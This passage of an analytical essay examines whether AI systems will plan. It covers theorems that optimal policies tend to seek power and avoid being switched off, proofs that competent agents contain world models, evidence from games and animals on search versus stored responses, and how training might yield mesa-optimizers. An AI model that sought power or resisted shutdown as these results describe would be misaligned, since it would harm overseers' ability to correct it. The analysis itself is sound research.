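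The bias towards having more choices later is more relevant, because an agent that is bad at comparing options gains less from having many of them. But this bias is weaker than it sounds. Thorstad reports that Gallow distinguishes a bias towards preserving options from one towards making them as likely as possible to remain, so an agent might avoid eliminating an option without doing anything to keep it available.

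The finding of no bias towards self-improvement counts against the strongest version of the self-improvement argument, which says that rationality alone would make almost any agent want to plan better. Much of this result is probably due to how the model samples desires. A random desire can attach a separate value to every complete future, so the agent is as likely to dislike the futures in which it has upgraded itself as to like them. An agent that wants paperclips, however, ranks futures by the number of paperclips in them, so every such agent is better off with an upgrade that raises the number. Bales and colleagues note that Gallow's negative results depend on sampling from the space of all possible desires. Kumar and Kokotajlo's maxim about planning to plan better could therefore hold for most goals that people would give a machine, even if it fails for most logically possible desires.

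### Optimal policies and power

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states. An agent moves between the states and receives a reward in each one, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Thorstad gives their definition of the power that an agent has in a state *s*:

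Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, V* is the total discounted reward the best policy would collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because power concerns what the agent can still achieve. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

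A small example has four states:

```
start ---> off (stay forever)
  |
  +------> hall (stay or move on) ---> library (stay forever)
```

Suppose the off state, the hall and the library have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, with all six orders equally likely. An agent that is off can only stay off, so its power is the average reward, 2. An agent in the hall can choose the hall or the library, whichever has the higher reward, so its power is the average of the higher reward, 8/3 (about 2.67).

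The theorem generalises this. Suppose that, once we relabel the states, the futures available from one state include a copy of all the futures available from another. Then, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states give the first state more power as give the second more. If no other action leads to the states in these futures, moving towards the first state is also optimal under at least as many shuffles as moving towards the second. In the example, a patient agent should enter the hall under four of the six orders and switch off under two. If γ is below one half, the agent is too impatient to cross a poor hall to reach a good library, so the split is three to three, a tie that the theorem allows.

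A machine could choose its actions from a table with two entries: at the start, go to the hall; in the hall, go to the library. If the library has the highest reward and γ is large enough, this machine follows an optimal policy. It keeps its options open and avoids being switched off, as the theorem would lead us to expect, but it doesn't predict anything. The theorem is only about which policies have the best results.

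In this model, an agent also cannot gain by planning better. Power depends on what the best policy could achieve from a state, so a poor planner and an excellent one in the same state have the same power. Better planning could matter only if we added it to the model, for instance through states that an agent can reach only after upgrading its planning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) similarly assume that the agent takes the best feasible strategy when they argue, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, that agents will tend to gather resources.

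### Why competent agents must contain world models

A more recent theorem does show something that a system must contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The result bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations. Developers have since built fairly general agents without deliberately giving them world models, which seemed to support Brooks.

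The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see which state it is in, the probabilities of what happens next never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Goals consist of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, each either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

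An agent here is a deterministic rule that chooses an action given a goal and the history so far. Its failure rate, *δ*, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and *δ* is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, but assumes nothing about its architecture, its training or the consistency of its preferences.

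Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate of every such probability, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table shows this maximum error for a transition that happens half the time.

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
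|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Greater depth can compensate for much lower competence. An agent that achieves goals of depth 1,001 only a tenth as often as the best agent must still have the probability of a transition right to within 0.07. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If a transition happens one time in a hundred, even a perfect agent at depth 101 may be wrong by 0.014, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent need not know that the transition can happen.

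### How the proof works

In the proof, an observer extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals and looking at its first action. Suppose that each time a robot presses a button, a door opens with probability *P*, which the observer wants to know. The observer gives the robot a choice between two goals. In both, it must press the button ten times, returning to the button after each attempt. It achieves the first goal if the door opens at most *r* times and the second if the door opens more than *r* times. The two goals also require different first actions, so the robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen.

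If *P* is 0.3, the door will open at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect robot will therefore choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most *r*" when *r* is 3 or higher. An observer who sees it switch at 3 can infer that *P* is between about 0.26 and 0.35. A hundred presses would give a much narrower range. A robot with a positive failure rate may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

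The robot can always get back to the button eventually, because every state is reachable from every other. Its best chance of success therefore depends only on *P*. By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and result, the observer can reconstruct the whole world model without looking inside the robot. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs competence only on these test goals, not on every goal the theorem mentions.

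They also tested the method on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each agent on a record of random movements and made the agents more competent by lengthening it. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. Even so, as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, the average error in the extracted model fell at about the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in simple environments, although 20 states is very few.

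The result is different for agents that look only one step ahead, where every goal has the form "be in one of these states at the next step". Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract useful limits on the transition probabilities from an optimal policy for such goals. An agent trying to reach a platform in one step needs to know only that going left is more likely to work than going right, not whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. When a goal takes several steps, a ranking of actions is no longer enough, because the agent may have to choose between a plan whose first step is likely to work and second is unlikely to, and a plan with the opposite pattern.

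### What it means to contain a model

The theorem establishes that the information is in the policy, but Richens and colleagues are explicit that it does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan. The robot with the button could, without predicting anything, look up the right first action for each value of *r* in a table. The observer could extract *P* from this robot as easily as from one that calculates. The table contains the information because whoever wrote it, or whatever training process produced it, had to take *P* into account.

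This is still a stronger conclusion than earlier theorems support. Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that a certain kind of controller acts without randomness, and not, as is supposed, that anything which controls a system well must be a model of it. Such a controller, they note, might do the same thing in every state. They make a similar complaint about the theorems behind expected-utility theory. Even if we can assign beliefs and desires to an agent that moves at random, it may not have learned anything about its surroundings. Their own theorem requires the extracted model to match the actual environment.

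An extension of the theorem makes the difference between containing a model and planning easier to see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent never acts randomly and always knows which state it is in. It also shows that an observer can reconstruct the model using much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives. For agents that act randomly, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing.

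Cifuentes proves that, surprisingly, an optimal agent that can't see where it is can move at random after choosing its first action. Because the goals have no deadline, it will eventually pass through the right state often enough. It only needs to do the arithmetic for the first choice, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. This agent must contain accurate information about its world, yet almost everything it does is unplanned. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if taking a long time were penalized.

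### Uneven competence and memory

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, which is a problem for a theorem that assumes one failure rate for every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable for any agent that is less than optimal and chooses its action from the current state and the goal alone. Whatever limit below 1 we set on its failure rate, the agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal.

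Suppose, for example, that an agent does 99 per cent as well as the best agent at each subgoal, and that these shortfalls multiply. It then succeeds about 37 per cent as often as the best agent at depth 100, and less than 1 per cent as often at depth 500. An agent's failure rate will usually rise in this way as its goals get deeper, which changes how we should read the table of errors above. For this agent, the guarantee on an even-chance transition is tightest at a depth of about 100, where the error is at most 0.12, and it weakens at greater depths.

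Lu and colleagues propose judging an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. A web agent's success may depend on a single step such as logging in, and it can be quite wrong about pages that it never needs. For a transition that passes their test, they prove an error of at most:

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

This bound applies to failure rates below one half. For an even-chance transition, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, it guarantees an error of at most about 0.04, half what the original formula gives. But its second term does not shrink as goals get deeper, so at a depth of 10,001 the original formula is better, provided the agent still meets that formula's stricter condition. The test also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about facts the tester already has but cannot discover new ones.

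*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in. Suppose two environments look the same at a junction but require different turns there. The driver who faces a closed road is in this position, since the road looks the same on market days as on other days. The paper shows that if an agent does well enough in both environments, its memory must differ between them when it reaches the junction.

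How well an agent must perform for the theorem to apply depends on the stakes. If a good agent always reaches the junction, a wrong turn adds ten minutes, and discounting reduces that to nine, then the theorem applies to any agent that falls short of the best by less than four and a half minutes. Its conclusion is about the agent's internal state. It rules out a fixed response to each junction, but not a driver who keeps a note that reads "market today" and follows the rule "if there is a note, turn right". Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that separate memories do not amount to a recoverable model of how the environment works. To show that such a model can be recovered, they have to assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a further set of goals, chosen to test one-step predictions.

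Agents with only one goal need to know less about the world than agents with many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information about the environment is contained in policies that are optimal for a single reward function, and finds that it is incomplete. This fits the proof by Richens and colleagues, which changes the goal and tracks how the action changes. A program that does one job in a stable setting can therefore do it very well with only a small part of a world model.

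### Search, the other half of planning

Planning requires search as well as a world model, and search does not appear in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A driver might know every road in town and how busy each one gets, yet wait at a closed barrier until it opens because she never considers another route.

Search can fail even when prediction is perfect. *IMWM* (2026) reports an experiment with planners that searched by trying out many sequences of actions and concentrating on the most promising ones. One planner predicted results with a learned world model. Another used the true dynamics of the environment, so its predictions were always right. Both were limited to the same amount of search. On a navigation task with two rooms, the planner with perfect predictions scored 85.5, slightly less than the planner with the learned model, which scored 87.7. A third system, which added a separate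 "intuition" model to its world model to help the search, scored 99.2. The planner with perfect predictions failed in 87 episodes, and in 86 of them its search had apparently not produced any plan that would have worked.

This is evidence about one search method on a small set of tasks, and more computation might have helped. It does show that a better world model need not make a better planner. An agent that had to acquire a model to become competent would have the information that planning needs, but it would still need an effective way to search through possible actions, and time to do it. The evidence therefore weakens the inference from the world-model theorem that such an agent would need little more in order to plan.

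Some AI safety researchers have looked for a theorem that covers both world models and search. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a LessWrong post, discusses the conjecture that any system that steers distant parts of the world into a small subset of their possible states must contain a world model and a search process. The post quotes an offer of $5,000 for a precise statement and proof, made when the researcher leading the work had not yet proved it. The theorems above don't settle the conjecture because they don't cover search.

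Even stating the conjecture is difficult. A reader of the post pointed out that a black hole steers matter from far away into a small range of states, yet presumably contains no model or search process. The reply was that one such counterexample might be enough in principle, but it might instead show that the problem description was missing something. A large enough table of stored responses poses the same difficulty, so a theorem showing that the behaviour requires planning would have to exclude such tables, most obviously by limiting how much the system can store.

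## When planning beats stored responses

A large enough table of stored responses can match any planner, but real systems have limited memory, training and time to act. Depending on the task, either a table or a planner may need far fewer of these resources.

### A courier's table and a courier's map

In a town with 100 junctions and 100 delivery addresses, a courier who relies on stored responses needs one for every pair of junction and address, such as "at the church, for the bakery, turn left". That makes 10,000 entries. A courier who plans can carry a map instead. If four roads lead out of every junction, the map has 400 entries, but she has to search it for a route each time.

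Now suppose the town has ten bridges, each of which may be open or shut on a given day. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the best turn may differ in each, so the full table grows to 10.24 million entries. The map grows by ten bits, one for each bridge. An eleventh bridge would double the table but add only one bit to the map.

A courier who learns only by experience would need 28 years to meet every case in the table once, even if she passed 1,000 junctions a day and never met the same case twice. A courier with a map can handle a new combination of closures the first time it occurs, provided the map is right.

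These figures exaggerate the difficulty of relying on stored responses. Most bridges don't affect most journeys, and one rule, such as "if the north bridge is shut, use the next one downstream", could replace thousands of entries. A system that generalises well from its experience can therefore store far less than the full table.

Searching can also take far more computation than remembering. A courier who only drives from the depot to the hospital needs perhaps 20 stored turns and no search. If she planned the trip naively, by comparing every sequence of turns through 20 junctions with four options each, she would have 4²⁰ sequences to check, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checked a million a second would take almost 13 days.

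The courier can make this search easy by noting the quickest way she has found to each junction and ignoring slower ones, because the roads ahead are the same however she got there. She then needs to examine each of the 400 map entries only about once. This works because the town has just 100 junctions. A chess program can't note the best way to every position because there are far too many, so it has to leave most of the possibilities unexamined.

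### What a computation is worth

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a general rule for deciding when to stop thinking and act. They treated each computation as an action that has a cost and may lead to a better decision. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the rule, the value of a computation is:

Value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

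The value of a computation is how much it improves the agent's decision, minus the time and other resources it uses, with both including any further computing the agent would go on to do. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act. This rule extends the concept of the value of information to an agent's own reasoning. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace that extension to work by Matheson in 1968.

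If the agent already has a stored response, planning is worthwhile when the expected gain over that response outweighs the time and effort planning takes. Suppose the courier's usual route takes 40 minutes, and she thinks studying the map has a one in five chance of revealing a route that takes 30. The expected gain is two minutes, so she should study the map only if doing so takes less than two minutes.

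The rule goes wrong if the agent values each computation separately. Suppose a shortcut takes 25 minutes if a bridge and a tunnel are both open and 60 minutes if either is shut, and each is open half the time. The courier can check either one in a minute. If she finds that the bridge is open, the shortcut still takes 42.5 minutes on average, so she would keep to her usual 40-minute route. Checking the bridge alone can't change her decision, so it seems worthless. But if she checks both, a quarter of the time she finds both open and saves 15 minutes, an average gain of 3.75 minutes. Checking takes only 1.5 minutes on average, because she can stop if the bridge is shut.

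Game-playing programs have the same problem. Many of them use Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating possible continuations and gives more simulations to the promising ones. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) points out that a single simulation often has zero value by the short-sighted calculation, which makes an algorithm stop too early. It calls the ideal allocation of simulations extremely difficult to achieve and proposes simpler rules. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) still emphasises the difference between a computation's immediate value and the value it gets from the later computations it makes possible.

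An agent that tried to apply the rule exactly would therefore spend much of its effort deciding what to think about. But it doesn't need to apply the rule, because evolution or training could give it a rough sense of when to stop and think, just as they could give it any other habit.

### How rats move from planning to habit

Experiments on rats suggest that brains switch between planning and stored responses. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for instance by pairing them with illness. Finally, they let the rat press the lever again but deliver no pellets, so it can't learn anything new about the result of pressing.

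After moderate training to press a lever for food pellets, rats press much less once the pellets lose their value, as they would if they foresaw what pressing leads to. After extensive training, they keep pressing. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this with two systems. One plans by searching a tree of possible actions and outcomes. The other stores a single number for each action that summarises how much reward has tended to follow it. That number contains no information about the pellets, so it doesn't change when they lose their value.

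Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever system, planning or stored values, is less uncertain about the value of an action. Early in training this is usually the planner, because each new experience immediately affects its estimates for every action that could lead to the same place. Stored values improve more slowly because information about a reward spreads back to earlier actions gradually. They become reliable with enough training, while each extra step of search still adds some error to the planner's estimates.

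The simulations reproduced several patterns from the experiments. Pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, became a habit, while entering the magazine, which is one step away, did not. When rats could take two different actions for two different foods, they kept planning after extensive training, and the model did the same because its experience was spread over more cases. The evidence about the magazine is weaker than the rest, and the model is meant to match the general patterns, not the exact numbers.

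This rule is about accuracy, so it can disagree with Russell and Wefald's. A search might give the better estimate but take too long to be worth doing. Daw and colleagues mention this possibility in their discussion and suggest that an animal could weigh the time or calories that further search would use against the reward it would bring. They also describe a compromise common in AI, which is to search a few steps ahead and use stored values beyond that.

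### Environments in which planning pays

Planning may bring no more reward than a less sophisticated way of choosing. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found this in a task that psychologists widely use to distinguish planning from habit. A participant first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to a different second choice, but 30 per cent of the time it leads to the other option's second choice. The participant then chooses again and may win money, with chances that drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

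Kool and colleagues simulated agents that mixed planning and stored values in different proportions. The agents that planned more earned no more, over the whole range of learning speeds and degrees of randomness that the simulations covered. The study identifies five reasons:

- The chances of winning were too similar for a better choice to matter much.
- They changed so slowly that trial and error could keep up.
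- A planner often failed to reach the state it had chosen.
- The second choice let every agent make up for a poor first one.
- A single win or loss revealed little about the chance of winning.

When Kool and colleagues designed a task without these features, planning did increase reward, and people relied on it more than in the original task. People therefore seem somewhat sensitive to whether planning increases their reward.

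The physical layout of an environment can also affect whether planning beats stored responses. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) modeled an animal crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. In one condition, the prey planned before every move by simulating its own actions and the predator's, covering up to 5,000 future states. In the other, it chose a complete path from a set of paths that had previously led to safety and followed it to the end.

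Mugan and MacIver varied how many obstacles the grid contained and found three patterns:

| Habitat | What successful prey did | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Mostly kept to the edges | No significant difference |
| Moderately cluttered | Took varied paths and hid behind obstacles | Planners survived more often |
| Densely cluttered | Mostly took similar paths | No significant difference |

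In the moderately cluttered grids, the best path depended on what the predator did, and there might be several good ones. A planner could adjust as the predator moved, but this required good eyesight as well as computation. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to five cells or fewer, planners in the grids with the most varied escape routes did about as well as prey that saw farther but relied on habit.

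The experiment somewhat favored planning. The planner had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, while the stored policy had to follow a fixed path even if the predator was waiting at the end of it. A richer stored policy, with a response to each position of the predator, would presumably do better. So the results show that flexibility helps in moderately cluttered places, but not that planning is the only way to get it.

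Mugan and MacIver relate their results to the evolution of vertebrates. When some vertebrates moved onto land about 380 million years ago, they could see around a hundred times farther than in water, which gave them time to consider what to do. *A short natural history of mental time travels* describes how objects often appear to fish within striking distance, where a quick escape reflex matters more than contemplation. The simulations make this account of the origins of planning more plausible, but they can't establish that planning evolved this way.

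Mugan and MacIver also tested a mixed strategy, in which the prey followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when it entered well-connected parts, where it had more options. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that planned constantly.

### Ravens, apes and the problem of the learned value

Researchers have also looked for longer-term planning in animals. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans selected suitable tools and kept them for use up to 14 hours later. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results for ravens, which chose tools they could use, and tokens they could exchange for food, up to 17 hours later. Ravens don't use tools in the wild, so these birds were unlikely to be following an instinct evolved for the purpose.

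Critics replied that the animals might not have been thinking about the future. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf pointed out that the ravens had already learned to associate the useful objects with food. A raven could pick up a tool because the tool itself had become attractive, without imagining the box it would later open. In 2018, Johan Lind supported this kind of explanation with simulations. His model, which learns only by association and lets objects gain value from the rewards that follow them, could reproduce much of the behaviour in the ape and raven studies.

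The experiments on rats address this same difficulty by spoiling the food. If a raven chose a tool because it foresaw opening the box, it should lose interest in the tool on learning that the box is gone for good, whereas a raven that merely valued the tool should still take it. A long delay between choice and reward does not distinguish these explanations, because a learned preference can also last overnight.

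### Search in games

Games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can turn off a program's search. In 2017 DeepMind, an AI company, did this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposed moves and estimated who was winning, and a tree search used those estimates to look ahead. DeepMind gave the full program an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone a rating of 3,055. Differences in Elo ratings predict results, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent. With a difference of 2,130 points, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

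The network alone was still a very strong player, so search was not the only source of the program's skill. Chess programs show a similar pattern. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, held a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, a later program built on the same ideas. The versions with search ran 400 simulations per move.

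| Program | Network alone, at its best | Network with search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without any search program. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained networks to predict these estimates. The largest network had 270 million parameters and played by choosing the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans and solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles.

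Memorisation could not explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position the network has never seen, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. The network's ability to generalise weakens the simple argument that stored responses fail wherever there are too many situations to list. But the network scored 2,299 in the tournament, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data, so it had not fully replaced the search.

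The network's skill also came from earlier search by Stockfish, which would have needed 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to produce the training data on a single processor. Another chess study, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. The study's own network found a famous manoeuvre in which the king walks across the board, which the study labels "long-term planning". That network might have found the manoeuvre by looking ahead internally, without a separate search program.

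### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, and tested them with different amounts of search. On a 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation for search, and this trade-off held until the program was barely searching.

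Jones was surprised that this exchange was so easy, because he had expected computation during play to be much less valuable than computation in training. He suggests that the key difference is that search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to prepare for the whole range of positions. But search has to be repeated at each new position, and training is done only once.

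Whether the exchange saves computation therefore depends on how many decisions the system will make. Suppose training takes 1 million units of computation and search takes 15 units a move. Raising training to 10 million units would reduce search to about 1 unit a move. The extra 9 million units would be recovered after roughly 643,000 moves, at a saving of about 14 units each. A program that plays millions of moves should train more, while one that faces a single difficult position should search.

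Other games depend less on search during play. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) noted that methods without a world model had until then been the most successful on Atari video games but fell far short in chess and Go. It introduced MuZero, which used a learned model and performed well on all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits MuZero with influencing later work on environments that involve chance, on complex sets of actions, and on learning from recorded data.

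Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) examined which parts of MuZero's success came from planning in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a box-pushing puzzle and small-board Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and the complete system got 100. A version that looked only one step ahead during training had a median score of 46.7, while a version that searched throughout training but not afterwards had a median of 90.3. Only small-board Go and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search after training.

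Hamrick and colleagues found that planning was valuable mainly for producing good stored responses. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance, even in Go. When they let trained systems run up to 625 simulations for each decision, the median score fell by 4.7 points compared with the usual amount of search, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated.

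Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning copes better with new situations. They trained systems on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simple version of Pac-Man and then gave them unfamiliar mazes. Search with a perfect model of the game helped somewhat, especially for systems that had seen few mazes, but these systems still did much worse than those trained directly on the new kind of maze. The search relied on the network to suggest moves and judge positions, and the network did both poorly in unfamiliar mazes. As in the *IMWM* experiment on navigation, the search needed a good way of choosing which possibilities to examine as well as accurate predictions.

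*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with more recent results from Hex. On a 13×13 board, a trained policy with search beat the same policy without search in 81.1 to 99.6 per cent of games. But the policy with search lost every game to a search program guided by better rules of thumb, so search did not make up for the policy's weaknesses.

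### Settled plans

People also combine planning and stored responses by planning once and then keeping to the result. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that creatures like us need settled plans because our time and attention are limited. We can't work out the best thing to do at every moment, so we decide some matters in advance and normally treat them as closed. Settled plans also let us coordinate with other people and with our own later activities.

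Suppose the courier decides on Monday to deliver medicine to the hospital at nine on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning she doesn't reconsider whether to go. She only has to work out which road to take, and she can turn down another job at nine without comparing the two. Bratman emphasises that plans are usually partial in this way. They leave details for later and narrow the options to consider then.

A settled plan is much like a stored response that the agent has made for itself. It saves computation because the agent doesn't have to work out again what to do, and it can fail for the same reason if circumstances change. If the hospital closes its entrance on Tuesday morning, the courier should reconsider the plan. But an agent that reconsidered its plans at every opportunity would lose most of the benefit of making them. Here too, the expected improvement has to justify the computation it takes.

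On Bratman's argument, planning is useful for agents with limited resources, but those same limits are also a reason not to plan continuously. An agent with unlimited, instant computation could work out what to do afresh at every moment, so it would not need settled plans to save effort. It might still want them so that others could rely on what it would do.

### Whether more power favours planning

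More powerful systems usually have faster computers, larger memories and more training. Faster computers speed up search, which favours planning, but larger memories and more training improve the stored responses, so planning adds less.

Faster computers make planning more worthwhile, but more training can make it less so by improving stored responses. Suppose a delivery company's planned routes are six minutes faster than its stored ones, but each takes four minutes to plan, so planning saves two minutes a journey. A computer ten times as fast would cut the planning time to 0.4 minutes and raise the saving to 5.6. But if more training also brought the stored routes within 0.3 minutes of the planned ones, planning would add 0.1 minutes to each journey. We therefore can't conclude that a system will plan more just because it is more powerful.

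Stored responses can eventually make planning unnecessary in a task whose best possible solution is within reach. Jones trained programs that reliably matched perfect play on the nine-by-nine Hex board. Search cannot improve a policy that is already perfect without it. Similarly, the courier who drives only to the hospital no longer needs to plan her route once she has found the fastest one.

Chess programs haven't reached the point where stored responses make planning redundant. Leela's network was 426 rating points stronger than AlphaZero's before either used search, yet search improved Leela almost as much as it improved AlphaZero. Leela's better network probably made its search more effective by directing it to better moves. This compares only two programs with the same number of simulations, so it doesn't establish a general trend, but it shows that stored responses can improve a lot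 without eliminating the gain from planning.

People will also give more capable systems harder jobs, and a job that depends on many changing circumstances is like the town with bridges. Ten more bridges would increase the full table from about 10 million entries to more than 10 billion, but would add only ten bits to the map. The system wouldn't need to learn most of those entries if a few simple rules covered them. Planning has its clearest advantage when such rules fail, the world model remains accurate, and a mistake would do more harm than the delay from planning.

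A powerful system could use stored responses for familiar decisions and plan when the situation is new or the stakes are high, as Mugan and MacIver's mixed strategy did in a limited way. With more training, it might plan a smaller share of its decisions even as the ability to plan became more valuable. For a system that only ever repeats one route, that ability would use resources without improving its decisions.

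## How training can produce planning that nobody designed

A delivery company could write a program that searches a map for routes. Or it could train a neural network that starts with no map and no search program, and score it on its deliveries. A neural network contains a large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine what output (such as a left turn) it produces for a given input (such as a view of a junction). Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to raise the score. The company never specifies how the network should choose its turns, and usually can't tell afterwards how it does.

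The argument that this process can produce planning has four steps:

1. Training strengthens whatever internal computation raises the score, whether or not anyone thought of it beforehand.
2. On some tasks, planning scores better than any stored responses that the network could learn with the same parameters and the same training.
3. Some setting of the parameters makes the network plan, and a series of small changes, each of which raises the score, leads to that setting.
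4. Training on such tasks will therefore tend to produce a network that plans.

The network never has to choose to plan, so the puzzle about systems that don't plan doesn't arise. But step 2 holds only for some tasks, as the comparison of the courier's table with her map showed. Step 3 can fail even where step 2 holds, because one part of a planner may be useless without the rest. Suppose one set of changes would make a network predict where each turn leads, and another would make it compare those predictions. If neither set raises the score by itself, training may strengthen neither. The theorem of Richens and colleagues partly addresses this worry, since a network that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must already contain the information that prediction needs.

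### Planning as a by-product

Carlsmith argues that planning could arise as a by-product of sophistication, which is one of his reasons for expecting AI systems to plan. Developers might train a system for something that doesn't look like planning, such as predicting text. If the system became sophisticated enough, he suggests, its internal computation might come to include making and executing plans, even though the developers neither expected nor wanted this. For example, a network that has to predict the next move in the record of a chess game would do better if it could work out what a good player would do.

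He offers this as a possibility, not a forecast, and a sophisticated network might rely on stored responses instead.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a more specific reason to expect planning. A general-purpose search process accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a plan for solving it. One example is a route-finder that accepts any start and destination, unlike a fixed list of turns, which works for only one trip. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, the route-finder might look for a route to Sacramento and then one from there to Seattle. Both are route-finding problems too, so the same procedure can solve the whole problem and each of its parts.

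Wentworth expects training to find such machinery because it is general and compact. Training on varied tasks favours components that help with many of them. Training also tends to find simple solutions, because they leave many parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings produce them. A procedure that a network can reuse for a thousand subproblems should need fewer parameters than a thousand separate tricks. This could apply even to a network with a single final goal, because pursuing that goal can involve many different subproblems.

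He expects the search to work much as people solve hard problems, by outlining a solution and then treating each step as a smaller problem. For example, a person in Los Angeles who has to be in Seattle tomorrow will decide to fly before she thinks about how to reach the airport. He doesn't expect the search to list and score every possible action, because that would need too much computation and memory.

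Search saves parameters only if the network can use the same parameters repeatedly. Many networks produce an output in one pass through a fixed series of layers, each with its own parameters. To run a procedure ten times in succession, such a network may have to learn ten copies of it. Whether training favours search may therefore depend on the network's design as well as on the task.

### Conditions that favour learned search

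Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out many of these conditions in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the training process the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer, in their terms, is a learned algorithm that itself performs optimization, such as a network that searches for good actions as it runs.

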